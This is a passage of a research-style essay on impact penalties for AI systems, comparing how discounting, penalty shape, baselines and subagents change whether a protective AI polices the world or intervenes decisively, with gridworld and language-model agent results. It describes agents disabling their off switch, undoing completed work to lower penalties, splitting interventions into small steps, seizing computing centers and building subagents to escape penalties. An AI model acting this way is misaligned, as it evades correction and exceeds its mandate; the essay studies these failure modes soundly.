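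A factor of 0.98 a month is a discount of about 22% a year. For 120 months of protection, the two plans break even at roughly 8% a year, and any lower rate favors the decisive intervention. Designers may choose a discount factor for purely technical reasons, such as keeping the total finite in a task with no end. Here that choice would also determine how the AI protects the world, even though interfering with a laboratory in ten years will disturb the people who work there just as much as interfering today.

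### How often threats arise

The figure of 0.5 units a month is an average that could come from one intervention every four months, or 30 in ten years, each with an impact of 2 units. If threats arose only once a year, policing would have a total impact of 20 units, and the AI would choose it over the decisive intervention. At two threats a year, both plans would have a total impact of 40 units. At one threat a month, the total for policing would be 240.

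Watching for threats may have an impact even when none arise. An AI that monitors every large computing center gains knowledge and access that would help it with many goals, and AUP counts such gains as impact. If the monitoring adds 0.1 units of impact a month, it adds 12 units over ten years. Policing then has the same total impact as the decisive intervention at 14 threats instead of 20.

The monthly impact of policing could also change. If it starts at 0.5 units and halves every two years, perhaps because governments improve their own defenses, the total for ten years is about 17 units. If it doubles every two years because cheaper hardware lets more groups build dangerous AI, the total is about 529, and policing exceeds the impact of the decisive intervention after about 42 months instead of 80. The AI would have to forecast the spread of technology years ahead to know which plan has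 less impact, and a small error in its estimate of the growth rate could reverse its choice.

More frequent threats don't automatically favor the decisive intervention, because they may make it larger as well. Stopping three well-known projects is a smaller intervention than preventing anyone with a room full of computers from starting one.

### When a looser allowance changes the choice

If the two plans protect the world equally well, the allowance decides only whether the AI acts. It can't make the AI prefer the plan with more impact. If the larger plan also protects better, it can. TurnTrout proved a rule for this, which he called the domination criterion. Let *u*₁ and *P*₁ be the success and impact of the smaller plan, and *u*₂ and *P*₂ those of a larger and more successful one. The AI prefers the larger plan when the allowance *A* satisfies:

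*A* > (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / (*u*₂ − *u*₁)

The extra success has to be worth the extra impact. Turner illustrated this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn earns $20 for one hour's work, and a newspaper route earns $45 for four hours. Someone who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn, even though the route pays $11.25 an hour, because the route's three additional hours bring in only $25, or about $8.33 an hour.

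Suppose that the world needs protection for only 40 months, so policing has a total impact of 20 units, while the decisive intervention still has an impact of 40. Policing has a 0.7 chance of success and the decisive intervention a 0.9 chance, while doing nothing is sure to fail. The AI starts to police once the allowance exceeds about 29, and prefers the decisive intervention only once the allowance exceeds (40 − 20)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 100. Without the option to police, the AI would make the decisive intervention at an allowance of about 44, so the lower-impact option more than doubles the allowance the designers must grant before the AI intervenes decisively.

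Under a hard limit of 50 units, the AI would choose the decisive intervention, because both plans fit within the limit and the decisive one is more likely to succeed. It would choose continual policing if the limit were replaced by a penalty with an allowance of 50.

Over 120 months, policing is the larger plan, with an impact of 60. If the decisive intervention is also more likely to succeed, the AI won't police at any allowance. But policing might protect better, since an AI that keeps policing can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when planning the decisive intervention. If policing has a 0.95 chance of success and the decisive intervention has 0.9, the AI prefers policing once the allowance passes 20/0.05 = 400. Raising the allowance therefore favors whichever plan is both larger and more effective, and over a long period that may be continual policing.

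Loosening the allowance can also lead the AI to choose a catastrophic plan. Turner tried to work out how far the designers could loosen it before that happened. In his example, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in success. The AI then won't choose a catastrophic plan until the allowance is at least three times the level at which it chooses a reasonable one. Turner suggested raising the allowance by the impact of one paperclip at a time.

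The gap may be much narrower for an AI that protects the world, because even a good decisive intervention is an enormous change. We can add to the 40-month case a catastrophic plan that is certain to prevent hostile superintelligence. If its impact is 80, twice that of the decisive intervention, the AI chooses it only when the allowance passes 400. If its impact is 50, the AI chooses it as soon as the allowance passes 100, just when the decisive intervention would have become better than policing. If designers raised the allowance slowly in this second case, the AI would do nothing until about 29, police at every setting up to 100, and then choose the catastrophic plan at the next increase, without ever choosing the decisive intervention.

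## How the shape of the penalty changes the answer

In the made-up example, a plain sum of impacts favors the decisive intervention, at 40 units, over 120 months of policing at 0.5 units a month. But designers could square each action's impact before adding, so that large actions weigh more, or take its square root, so that they weigh less. They could also add a fixed charge for every intervention, or count only the largest one. If the AI intervenes once a month, the penalties are:

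| How the penalty weighs impact | Decisive intervention | Policing for 120 months | When policing becomes the costlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 40 | 60 | After 80 months |
| Sum of squares | 1,600 | 30 | After 6,400 months |
| Sum of square roots | 6.3 | 85 | After about 9 months |
| Plain sum plus 1 per intervention | 41 | 180 | After about 27 months |
| Largest action only | 40 | 0.5 | Never |

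The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each row uses its own scale and designers would have to reset the allowance to match. Both plans protect the world equally well, so the AI takes the one with the lower penalty. It polices if the designers square each impact or count only the largest, and makes the decisive intervention in the other three cases. Squaring delays the argument against endless policing by more than 500 years but does not eliminate it.

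A slight curve in the penalty is enough to reverse the choice. If designers raise each impact to a power *p*, the two plans incur equal penalties when 80^*p* = 120, or *p* ≈ 1.09. The AI makes the decisive intervention if *p* is lower than that and polices if it is higher.

### The general rule

Let *f*(*x*) be the penalty for an action with impact *x*, with no penalty for doing nothing, and compare one action of 2 units with two actions of 1 unit. If the penalty is the square of the impact, the single action is penalized 4 and the pair 2. If it is the square root, the penalties are 1.4 and 2. If it is the impact plus a fixed amount of 1 per action, they are 3 and 4. A penalty that rises faster than impact (a convex penalty) favors spreading impact over many actions. A penalty that rises more slowly (a concave one), or that adds a fixed amount per action to the impact, favors concentrating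 it. A penalty equal to the total impact favors neither.

The rule concerns how the AI divides up its impact, which is not quite the same as the choice between decisive intervention and policing. With squared impacts, the AI could reduce the penalty for the decisive intervention by carrying it out gradually. Dividing it into *n* equal steps reduces the penalty from 1,600 to 1,600/*n*, which is lower than the penalty for policing if *n* is at least 54. Squaring therefore favors policing only if the AI can't carry out the decisive intervention gradually, perhaps because the people it wants to stop would notice and react.

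A fixed charge for each intervention encourages the AI to combine its small interventions. If it did each year's policing in a single sweep, it would make ten interventions of 6 units, and the total penalty would fall from 180 to 70. That is still more than the 41 for the decisive intervention, and a dangerous project might finish before the next sweep.

Squaring also removes Turner's guarantee that an AI can't lower its penalty by splitting an action into smaller steps. Reducing the AI's ability to reach a goal from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step is a change of 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. If the AI reduces it to 0.6 first and then to 0.5, the squared changes add up to only 0.05.

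The total penalty now depends on what counts as one action. If the AI divided its policing into daily actions, the total of squares would fall from 30 to about 1, and the total of square roots would rise from 85 to about 468. Neither change affects the choice here, but an AI that chooses how finely to divide its work can partly control its own penalty.

Designers can avoid this by squaring the running total instead of each action. The decisive intervention then has a penalty of 1,600 and policing has 3,600, so the AI ranks the plans as it would under the plain sum. But the same small intervention adds more to the penalty as the total grows. The first month of policing adds 0.25 and the last adds almost 60, so the AI would become less and less likely to respond to threats.

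Squaring makes sense if people can absorb and correct small changes but not enormous ones. A fixed charge makes sense if every intervention, however small, needs human review or can go wrong. Turner's formula already has something like a fixed charge, because it adds a small penalty to most actions.

### Saturation

Designers are unlikely to choose a square root deliberately, since it makes each further unit of damage matter less. But a measure with a maximum has a similar effect. Once an action reaches the maximum, the AI can make it more disruptive without increasing the penalty. Suppose the maximum is 10 units per action. The decisive intervention now counts as 10 instead of 40, while the small actions of policing still count in full. Policing then has the larger total penalty after 20 months instead of 80.

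Yudkowsky warned about an impact measure that gives every action the maximum score. Suppose designers define impact as the number of things an action affects. Every action changes everything a little, so all actions get the same penalty, and the penalty can't steer the AI toward gentler ones. If any movement by the AI changes the weather, it would have no reason to avoid aiming a lightning strike at something it wants to destroy.

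He worried that this fault might not show up in training. An AI with a crude picture of the world sees few connections between its actions and distant events, so it appears to keep its impact low. It might discover the other connections only after it had become too intelligent for people to shut down. Armstrong suggested counting only the effects that the AI can foresee, but Yudkowsky doubted that this was safe, because the rule might allow an AI to release a poison as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt.

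If the penalty adds up actions that are all saturated, the total depends only on how many there are. At 10 units each, the total penalty is 10 for the decisive intervention and 1,200 for policing. The AI would take as few actions as possible and ignore how large each one was.

Turner's measure also has a maximum, a raw penalty of 1 for any single action, but his allowance can still block large acts. Suppose making a paperclip has a raw penalty of 0.001 and the designers allow 50 paperclips' worth of impact. Raw penalties are then divided by an allowance of 0.05, so an act with the maximum raw penalty has a scaled penalty of 1/0.05 = 20. Success is worth at most 1, so the AI refuses any action with a raw penalty above 0.05.

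This protection weakens as the designers raise the allowance. If a decisive intervention is certain to succeed and has a raw penalty of 0.8, the AI will consider it only when the allowance passes 800 paperclips. Above 1,000 paperclips, the allowance exceeds the highest possible raw penalty, so the budget can't rule out any single action that is sure to succeed, however destructive. The AI would still prefer a plan with less impact if it found one that worked as well, but the measure could hardly distinguish a very large act from a catastrophic one.

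A penalty can also rise too fast. Yudkowsky once objected to a formula with a denominator that could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. An AI using it would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. To avoid this, he argued, the penalty for an extreme outcome must not grow faster than the outcome's probability shrinks.

Squaring makes this problem more likely. Suppose each month of policing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident with an impact of 1,000 units. This adds 0.1 units to the expected impact each month, or 12 over ten years. But if the AI squares the possible impacts before averaging them, the accidents add about 12,000 to the penalty for policing, far more than the decisive intervention's total of 1,600. If it averages first, as Turner's formula does, the total for policing is only about 43. Designers who want to favor small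 interventions therefore have to decide whether to square the impacts and, if so, whether to do it before or after averaging.

### Adjustment costs in economics

Economists face a similar question about factories. A factory that expands pays for new machines and also loses production while it installs them and retrains its workers. These additional losses are called adjustment costs. If they are convex, rising for example with the square of the investment rate, the factory does best to invest steadily, each year closing only part of the gap between the equipment it has and the equipment it wants. If it pays a fixed cost whenever it invests, it does better to wait until the gap is large and then buy a lot at once. It may even buy more than it needs, so that it can go longer before wear forces it to buy again.

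Real factories make both small, continual investments and occasional large ones. In annual records of about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1988, roughly 8% of the entries show almost no net investment. Nearly a fifth show investment of more than 20% of the plant's capital, and these large investments account for about half of the total. A model with only convex costs can't explain the idle years, and a model with only fixed costs predicts too many of them. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, found that a model with both convex and non-convex costs fits the plant data best.

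A protective AI with a fixed penalty for each intervention would have the same reason as the factory to do more than it currently needs, because a larger intervention could postpone the next one. When it stopped one dangerous project, it might also shut down a chip supplier that could have served the next three.

Designers could encourage moderately sized interventions by making the penalty for each action a fixed amount *c* plus the square of the action's impact. The total penalty for a large job is then lowest when the AI divides it into steps with an impact of √*c* each. If *c* is 1, the AI would divide the 40-unit intervention into 40 steps of 1 unit, for a total penalty of 80. If *c* is 4, it would take 20 steps of 2 units, for a total of 160. Economists can estimate a factory's adjustment costs from its behavior, but the designers of an impact penalty have to decide how the AI should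 behave and choose the penalty's shape accordingly.

### Sparse control

Engineers use related mathematics to design machines that act as rarely as possible. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014), in *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, cite a car that switches off its engine instead of idling and a train that coasts. In their basic problem, a controller has to bring a system to a target state by a fixed time. It can push in either direction with a strength of at most 1, and the goal is to minimize the time it spends pushing, regardless of how hard it pushes.

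The solution is usually what engineers call bang-off-bang, meaning that the controller pushes at full strength or not at all. Under a technical condition called normality, minimizing the total amount of pushing, or fuel, gives exactly the same solutions. Since the strength never exceeds 1, the fuel used can't exceed the time spent pushing, and for a bang-off-bang controller the two are equal. If such a controller also uses the least possible fuel, no other controller can do the job in less pushing time. *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption* (Ikeda and Nagahara, 2015) shows that the sparsest control is bang-off-bang even without normality.

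Nagahara's group also added a squared term to the fuel cost, which makes the controller change its strength smoothly instead of jumping between off and full. Giving the squared term more weight makes the control smoother and reduces the time the controller spends at rest, which is consistent with the rule for convex penalties.

The limit on strength is essential when the controller is penalized only for the time it spends pushing. Suppose that it has to move something 40 units. Without a limit, it could push with a strength of 40 for one hour, 80 for half an hour, or 160 for a quarter of an hour. Each plan has a lower penalty than the last, and a stronger, shorter push can always lower it further. Nagahara and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the problem has no solution without the limit, because the plans approach an infinitely strong push that lasts no time. An impact penalty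 that counts interventions but ignores their size has the same defect, since it gives the AI no reason to restrain the one intervention it makes.

Even a strong preference for acting rarely can lead to repeated actions. In the basic problem, the controller can stay off after the system reaches the target if nothing disturbs it, but it has to push again if disturbances continue. For this case, Nagahara and colleagues designed a controller that measures the system from time to time and plans a new sparse control after each measurement. In a simulation with random disturbances, it pushed about 15% of the time. They also found that limiting the controller to less pushing may let the system stray further from the target.

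Likewise, a fixed penalty for each intervention would make an AI facing a recurring danger intervene in occasional bursts, unless one intervention could end the danger permanently. An intervention is decisive only if it can do that, and no penalty can make such an intervention possible.

Acting rarely also requires an accurate model of what will happen between actions. Ganguly and Kashima (2026), in *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control*, note that sparse control is typically not robust to uncertainty. They extend the method to linear systems whose properties are known only within a range, and require one plan to work for every possibility in that range, though the plan only has to bring the system into a target region instead of to an exact state. An AI planning a decisive intervention could similarly look for one that works under many forecasts, but that intervention might have to be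 larger than one designed for a single forecast.

### Many permitted steps

Designers could also set a hard limit on each action. A limit of 1 unit forbids the decisive intervention as a single act but allows policing at 0.5 units a month. Capping the measure itself at 1 unit would have the opposite effect, because it would make the decisive intervention look as small as one ordinary action.

Whether the limit permits the AI's policing depends on how the AI schedules it. If the average of 0.5 units comes from one intervention of 2 units every four months, the limit forbids each of these interventions. The AI might get around this by dividing each one into two steps, but it could also divide the decisive intervention into 40 steps of 1 unit. For example, it might gain access to one more computing center each month, never exceeding the limit, until it controlled nearly all of them. An AI's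 mandate can widen through small steps in the same way.

A penalty that counts only the largest action has this weakness too. After one intervention of 0.5 units, the AI can make any number of others of the same size without adding to its penalty. If it makes the decisive intervention, no later action of up to 40 units adds to the penalty.

A per-action limit at least slows the AI down. At one step a month, the decisive intervention would take more than three years, and people could stop it partway through. But they would have to recognize what the steps were adding up to, even though the limit kept each one too small to look alarming.

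A limit on total impact prevents small actions from accumulating without end. But a limit of 50 units, which would end policing after 100 months, would still allow the 40-unit decisive intervention. Adding a limit of 1 unit per action would only force the AI to carry out the intervention gradually. The designers could rule it out entirely only by setting the total limit below 40 units, which would end policing in less than 80 months. A limit on the rate, such as 6 units a year, would let policing continue indefinitely but would also let the AI complete the intervention in 80 months. Since ten years of policing has a larger total impact than the intervention, no limit based only on the amount of impact can allow all of the policing and also prevent the AI from carrying out the intervention in small steps.

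## How the baseline decides whether a lasting change is charged once or repeatedly

The made-up comparison so far includes the decisive intervention's 40 units only once, in the month the AI acts. That is correct if the penalty measures how much each new action changes the world. But designers can instead have the AI measure each month how far the world has moved from a baseline. A change that lasts ten years then adds to the penalty every month for ten years.

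*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this second form of penalty. At every step, the AI's score is its reward for the task minus *β* × *d*, where *d* is the distance between the current state of the world and the baseline state, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. The baseline determines whether a change the AI made long ago still adds to *d*.

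### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began work. The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted, so changes that would have happened anyway don't count. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action, so it includes the effects of everything the AI did earlier.

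Suppose that the AI calculates its penalty once a month for 120 months. Under the initial-inaction baseline, a permanent decisive intervention keeps the world 40 units from the baseline, so its total penalty is 40 × 120 = 4,800 units. The total for policing depends on how long its effects last. If each month's 0.5 units fade before the next month, the total is 60. If they persist and add up, the distance is 0.5 units in the first month, 1 in the second and 60 in the last, and the total is:

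0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 120) = 3,630

Under the stepwise baseline, the decisive intervention adds 40 units to the penalty in the first month and nothing afterwards, because its effect is then part of the baseline. The totals are again 40 units for the decisive intervention and 60 for the continual small ones.

The starting-state baseline also counts changes that the AI didn't cause. The table assumes that the world drifts 1 unit a month from where it started and that this drift adds to the AI's own effects.

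| Baseline | Decisive intervention | Policing, effects fade | Policing, effects persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 12,060 | 7,320 | 10,890 |
| Initial inaction | 4,800 | 60 | 3,630 |
| Stepwise inaction | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The AI polices under the first two baselines and intervenes decisively under the stepwise one. If the effects of policing persist, the first two baselines also favor the decisive intervention, but only after 159 months.

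The initial-inaction baseline counts against the decisive intervention because the intervention's effects last. If the effects of both plans faded by 10% a month, the totals would be about 400 units for the decisive intervention and 555 for policing, and the AI would choose the decisive intervention again. At that rate, though, the intervention would lose half its effect within seven months, so it would hardly be decisive.

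The starting-state baseline also gives the AI a reason to resist changes that other people make. If a 60-unit intervention stopped all further drift, its total would be 60 × 120 = 7,200 units, which is less than the 7,320 for policing. The AI would then choose a decisive intervention larger than its task required, to keep the world as it was when people switched the AI on.

### When doing nothing leads to catastrophe

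These totals leave out the catastrophe the AI is supposed to prevent. If the world would be destroyed without the AI, an intact world is very far from the inaction baseline. Suppose this difference measures 1,000 units and a threat arises every four months, starting in month 4. Each threat would destroy the world that month unless the AI prevented it.

Under the initial-inaction baseline, the imagined world is in ruins from month 4 onward. Both plans keep the real world intact, so each receives a penalty of 1,000 units a month for the remaining 117 months, or 117,000 in total. That far exceeds any budget considered so far, but it is the same for both plans, so their ranking doesn't change.

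Under the stepwise baseline, the total penalty for prevention depends on how far ahead the AI looks. To measure delayed effects, the AI forecasts the two futures that Turner's formula compares, one with the action and one without it, assuming that it does nothing afterwards in either. Researchers call these forecasts inaction rollouts.

If the AI compares the two futures only one month ahead, a decisive intervention at the start incurs no penalty for preventing the catastrophe, because the world would have survived that month anyway. Policing stops each threat just as it arises, so each of its 30 interventions incurs a penalty of 1,000 units, for a total of 30,000.

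If the AI instead compares the futures at the end of the ten years, the decisive intervention incurs 1,000 units. Policing also incurs 1,000, because only its last intervention counts. If the AI stopped after any earlier one, the next threat would destroy the world, so the world would end up in ruins whether or not the AI had made that intervention. The decisive intervention therefore has the lower total penalty, because its other impacts add 40 units and those of policing add 60.

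Krakovna's group averages over the whole forecast and gives later steps less weight. With a monthly discount factor of 0.98, each policing intervention gains four months of safety and incurs a penalty of about 78 units, or 2,329 for all 30. The decisive intervention incurs a penalty of about 922 units.

The stepwise baseline therefore favors the decisive intervention at all three settings. But if the budget is 50 units, the intervention stays within it only when the AI looks one month ahead, because at the other two settings prevention adds to the 40 units and takes the total over 50. Such an AI could stop a danger only by acting well in advance.

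Comparing the world with a ruined one can also let side effects go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, which incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because doing nothing would have led to a crash. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm, including policing. A policing AI might black out a city to stop one laboratory. If its measure counts only losses, the blackout adds no penalty, because the city would otherwise have been destroyed.

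AUP, which counts change in either direction, could even encourage the blackout. If saving the world intact counts as 1,000 units of change and saving it with one city blacked out counts as 990, the blackout lowers the penalty. The decisive intervention has the same problem while the AI carries it out. Afterwards, though, doing nothing is safe, so the AI can judge its later actions against an intact world.

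### Counting only losses

Designers can keep successful prevention out of the penalty by counting only what the AI makes impossible or harder. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, works this way. The reachability of a state is 1 if the world is already in it, 0 if the AI can never bring it about, and in between if the AI would need some number of steps. The distance from the baseline is then:

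*d* = average over all states *s* of max( *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0 )

*R* is the reachability of *s* from the baseline state or the current state. More states are reachable from an intact world than from a ruined one, so saving the world adds little or nothing to the penalty under either plan.

An earlier, simpler candidate for the penalty was the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases incurs no larger a penalty than breaking one. An irreversible decisive intervention would incur the maximum penalty whatever its size.

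Counting only losses lets the AI gain power without penalty. A protective AI could take control of every computing center on Earth and be penalized only for the outcomes it could no longer reach as a result.

### Delayed effects and offsetting

Without forecasts, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it falls off the end and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

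*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calculates how much the choice of baseline can change the penalty. In its example, people will shut down an AI unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an AI that waited could still disable it at the second. If the AI instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the paper's experiments, the penalty would be 250.

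Forecasts solve this problem but leave another, which Victoria Krakovna later described as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Suppose an AI has to drive down a straight road, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the AI accelerates, it forecasts that the car will hit the pedestrian if the AI does nothing more, so it incurs the penalty at once. From then on, the collision is part of the baseline, so braking would not cancel the penalty and might add to it.

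The initial-inaction baseline does give the AI a reason to brake, because the pedestrian would be unharmed if the AI had never driven. But after an AI has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, the same baseline gives it a reason to put the vase back. Whether people want the AI to undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the task.

The initial-inaction baseline encourages the AI to undo a decisive intervention after receiving the reward, even when the intervention should stay in place. Suppose the AI has an allowance of 50, receives its whole reward of 1 when the intervention succeeds, and incurs a penalty of 40 for each month the intervention lasts. If it leaves the intervention in place for 120 months, it scores 1 − 4,800/50 = −95. If it undoes the intervention after a month, it scores 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive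 to repair side effects. If shutting down computing centers gradually cut hospitals off from their records, the AI would already have incurred the penalty for that loss and could not reduce it by restoring the records.

A policing AI has more to gain from offsetting. To stop a dangerous project, it might take control of a laboratory's computers for a week. Giving the computers back reduces its penalty under the initial-inaction baseline but not under the stepwise baseline. With the initial-inaction baseline, cleaning up like this every month could reduce its ten-year total penalty from 3,630 units to 60.

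Krakovna suggested keeping the initial-inaction baseline and rewarding the AI for as long as the task remains done, so that it would lose the reward if it undid the result. If a reward of 1 is spread evenly over 120 months, the AI gains 1/120 for each month of safety and loses 40/*A* for each month that the decisive intervention stays in place, where *A* is the allowance. It leaves the intervention in place only if *A* is above 4,800. The monthly reward also gives the AI a reason to keep protecting the result, which makes the decisive intervention more like an open-ended mandate.

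Her alternative was to restart the inaction baseline whenever the AI receives a reward. The baseline would include the decisive intervention once it had succeeded. A policing AI that received a reward every month would restart its baseline every month, so the totals would return to about 40 and 60.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the AI plans for a fixed window and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that window. They think some short-term offsetting is useful, as when a robot closes the door behind it on the way to buy groceries. Reversing a change made long ago is more dangerous, because people may have based decisions on it.

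The length of the window can reverse the AI's choice. If the effects of policing persist, a one-month window gives a penalty of 40 units for the decisive intervention and 60 for policing. With a three-month window, both totals are 120. With a one-year window, they are 480 and 390, so the AI chooses policing.

Naiff and Goel also describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and others in which the AI's total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. After ten years, the penalty would be 40 units for the decisive intervention. For policing, it would be 60 if the effects persisted and at most 0.5 if they faded. An AI could do great damage along the way without increasing its total penalty if it repaired everything by the end.

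### Experiments in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these predictions in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes in each world and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each combination of baseline and measure, they tried eight values of *β* and kept the best one.

One of their gridworlds is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or an AUP measure took the dish away, because they would be penalized if the customer ate it. Under both inaction baselines, they left it on the belt.

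In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under the initial-inaction baseline, agents with the discounted form of relative reachability collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, but under the stepwise baseline they left it off. Agents with an undiscounted version that counted only losses of reachability left the vase off the belt even under the initial-inaction baseline. They incurred no penalty for the rescue because they could reverse it at any time.

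Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds in 2019. In four of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and in the fifth it earned the point for rescuing a vase. The researchers deducted 2 points for a side effect, but the agent didn't see this deduction. AUP with a stepwise baseline and nine-step forecasts achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time:

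| Change to AUP | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Initial-inaction baseline | Put the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Starting-state baseline | Stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone, and disabled its off switch |
| Counting only losses | Disabled its off switch |
| No forecasts | Disabled its off switch |

Relative reachability also led the agent to disable its off switch, because avoiding shutdown didn't reduce what it could do.

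In an earlier gridworld that Turner described in 2018, an AUP agent had to cross the path of a moving dog without running it over. The agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross. AUP compares futures in which the agent stops after each action, so crossing sooner would have added to the penalty even though the full plan was harmless, because an agent that stopped partway would be in the dog's way. Near the end of the plan, too little time remained for stopping there to add to the penalty.

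Both protective plans contain steps like that. An AI might have to take control of many computing centers before it can safely shut them down, and leaving the job half done could be worse than never starting. Policing is dangerous to interrupt at almost any point. An AI that behaved like the agent with the dog would delay such steps until late in the epoch, even if the danger was growing.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers built each one to expose a particular fault. In both sets of experiments, the agents with inaction baselines also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The results confirm that the formulas create the predicted incentives, but they don't show how strong those incentives would be for a capable AI in the real world.

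### A larger and less predictable world

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbors they have, and a small disturbance can spread into a complicated pattern. They thought AUP and similar measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns and had to learn not to disturb green cells, which its reward didn't account for. AUP used only one additional goal, from a network trained to compress images of the world into a single number. The comparison agent learned by a standard method with no impact penalty.

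In the three tasks where little changed unless the agent acted, the AUP agent caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the comparison agent's side effects. In the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the comparison agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. The AUP agent earned less than the comparison agent in only one task. When the penalty was too heavy, it stopped moving.

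The researchers trained the agent with a stepwise penalty but scored its side effects against initial inaction, comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there without the agent. Penalizing each action once was therefore enough to keep the final world closer to the one without the agent, at least in these tasks.

They also tested a simple penalty on distance from the starting state. It worked fairly well in the three static tasks, where it usually prevented more side effects than AUP but earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

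AUP also gave small penalties to changes that the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate that it could put back. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in a few steps, its ability to achieve any goal can differ only slightly between them. This would favor policing by reversible means, such as pausing a training run instead of deleting it. A decisive intervention would benefit less if the AI made it hard to reverse to keep the danger from returning.

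### Tests on language-model agents

Recent tests of side effects use agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed the changes that each request authorized and checked every change the agent made against that list. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series might make an unauthorized change by canceling the whole series.

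The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The agents had no impact penalty, so the results indicate how often side effects occur without one. The test compares the agent's changes with what the user permitted, not with an inaction baseline, so an authorized change never counts as a side effect, however long it lasts.

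*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a penalty like AUP's to such agents and renews the baseline at every step. The method restrained a deliberately misaligned agent and reduced ethical violations in tests on separate programming problems and on text-based games.

None of the experiments described here gives an agent a recurring threat and a choice between countering it each time and ending it permanently. The gridworlds with a vase on a conveyor belt come closest, but each has only one vase to rescue. Researchers could add a new vase every few steps and a switch that permanently stops the belt. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent should use the switch when stopping the belt has less impact than rescuing all the remaining vases. Under an initial-inaction baseline, the stopped belt would add to the penalty at every later step, but so would every rescued vase that stayed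 intact.

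## One act that leaves machinery behind to do the policing

Besides making one large intervention or policing the world itself, a protective AI could build a machine to do the policing. The AI would act only once, but the machine would keep making small interventions for as long as it ran. Such a machine is a subagent, meaning another AI or device that the first AI builds or directs and that then acts on its own.

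Suppose, in the made-up example, that building the machine has a lasting impact of 5 units. The machine then causes 0.5 units of impact a month, as the AI's own policing would, and each month's effects fade before the next. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty for building the machine is 5.5 units, which is 5 for the machine and 0.5 for what it is doing at the time of the comparison. Later months add nothing, because the AI is idle and the baseline now includes the machine's work. The penalty is 40 units for the decisive intervention and 60 for the AI's own policing, so the AI builds the machine, even though the machine and its work have a total impact of 65 units over ten years.

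The initial-inaction baseline gives a different ranking. The machine keeps the world 5.5 units from the baseline for 120 months, a total of 660. That is much less than the 4,800 for the decisive intervention but more than the 60 for the AI's own policing, so the AI does the policing itself.

In this example, the AI measures the machine's effects correctly but counts them only once. It can reduce its penalty further by designing the subagent to exploit how the penalty measures impact.

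### Armstrong's gridworld

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) describes a robot, A, on a small grid. A can move one square per turn or do nothing. It earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east, and the reward is worth less the later it comes. The parts of a second robot lie next to A, and A can assemble and program it.

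The penalty comes from a simple form of AUP whose one additional goal is to get a robot onto a red button elsewhere in the world. If A is *d* turns away from the button, its ability to achieve this goal is *γ*^*d*, where *γ* is the discount factor. A starts 8 turns away. If *γ* is 0.9, a value chosen here for illustration, A's ability is about 0.43 at the start and would be 0.9 one turn from the button.

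Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains in this ability, compared with the initial-inaction baseline. If A never acted, it would stay 8 turns from the red button, so the penalty at each turn is proportional to:

max( *γ*^*d* − *γ*^8, 0 )

The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button. If the penalty is heavy, A avoids that corridor and takes a winding one instead, reaching the blue button in 28 turns. But a subagent could go through the short corridor in 9 turns, so A gets its reward sooner by building a subagent if that takes fewer than 19 turns. If building it took 5 turns, the reward would be worth about 0.23 instead of 0.05.

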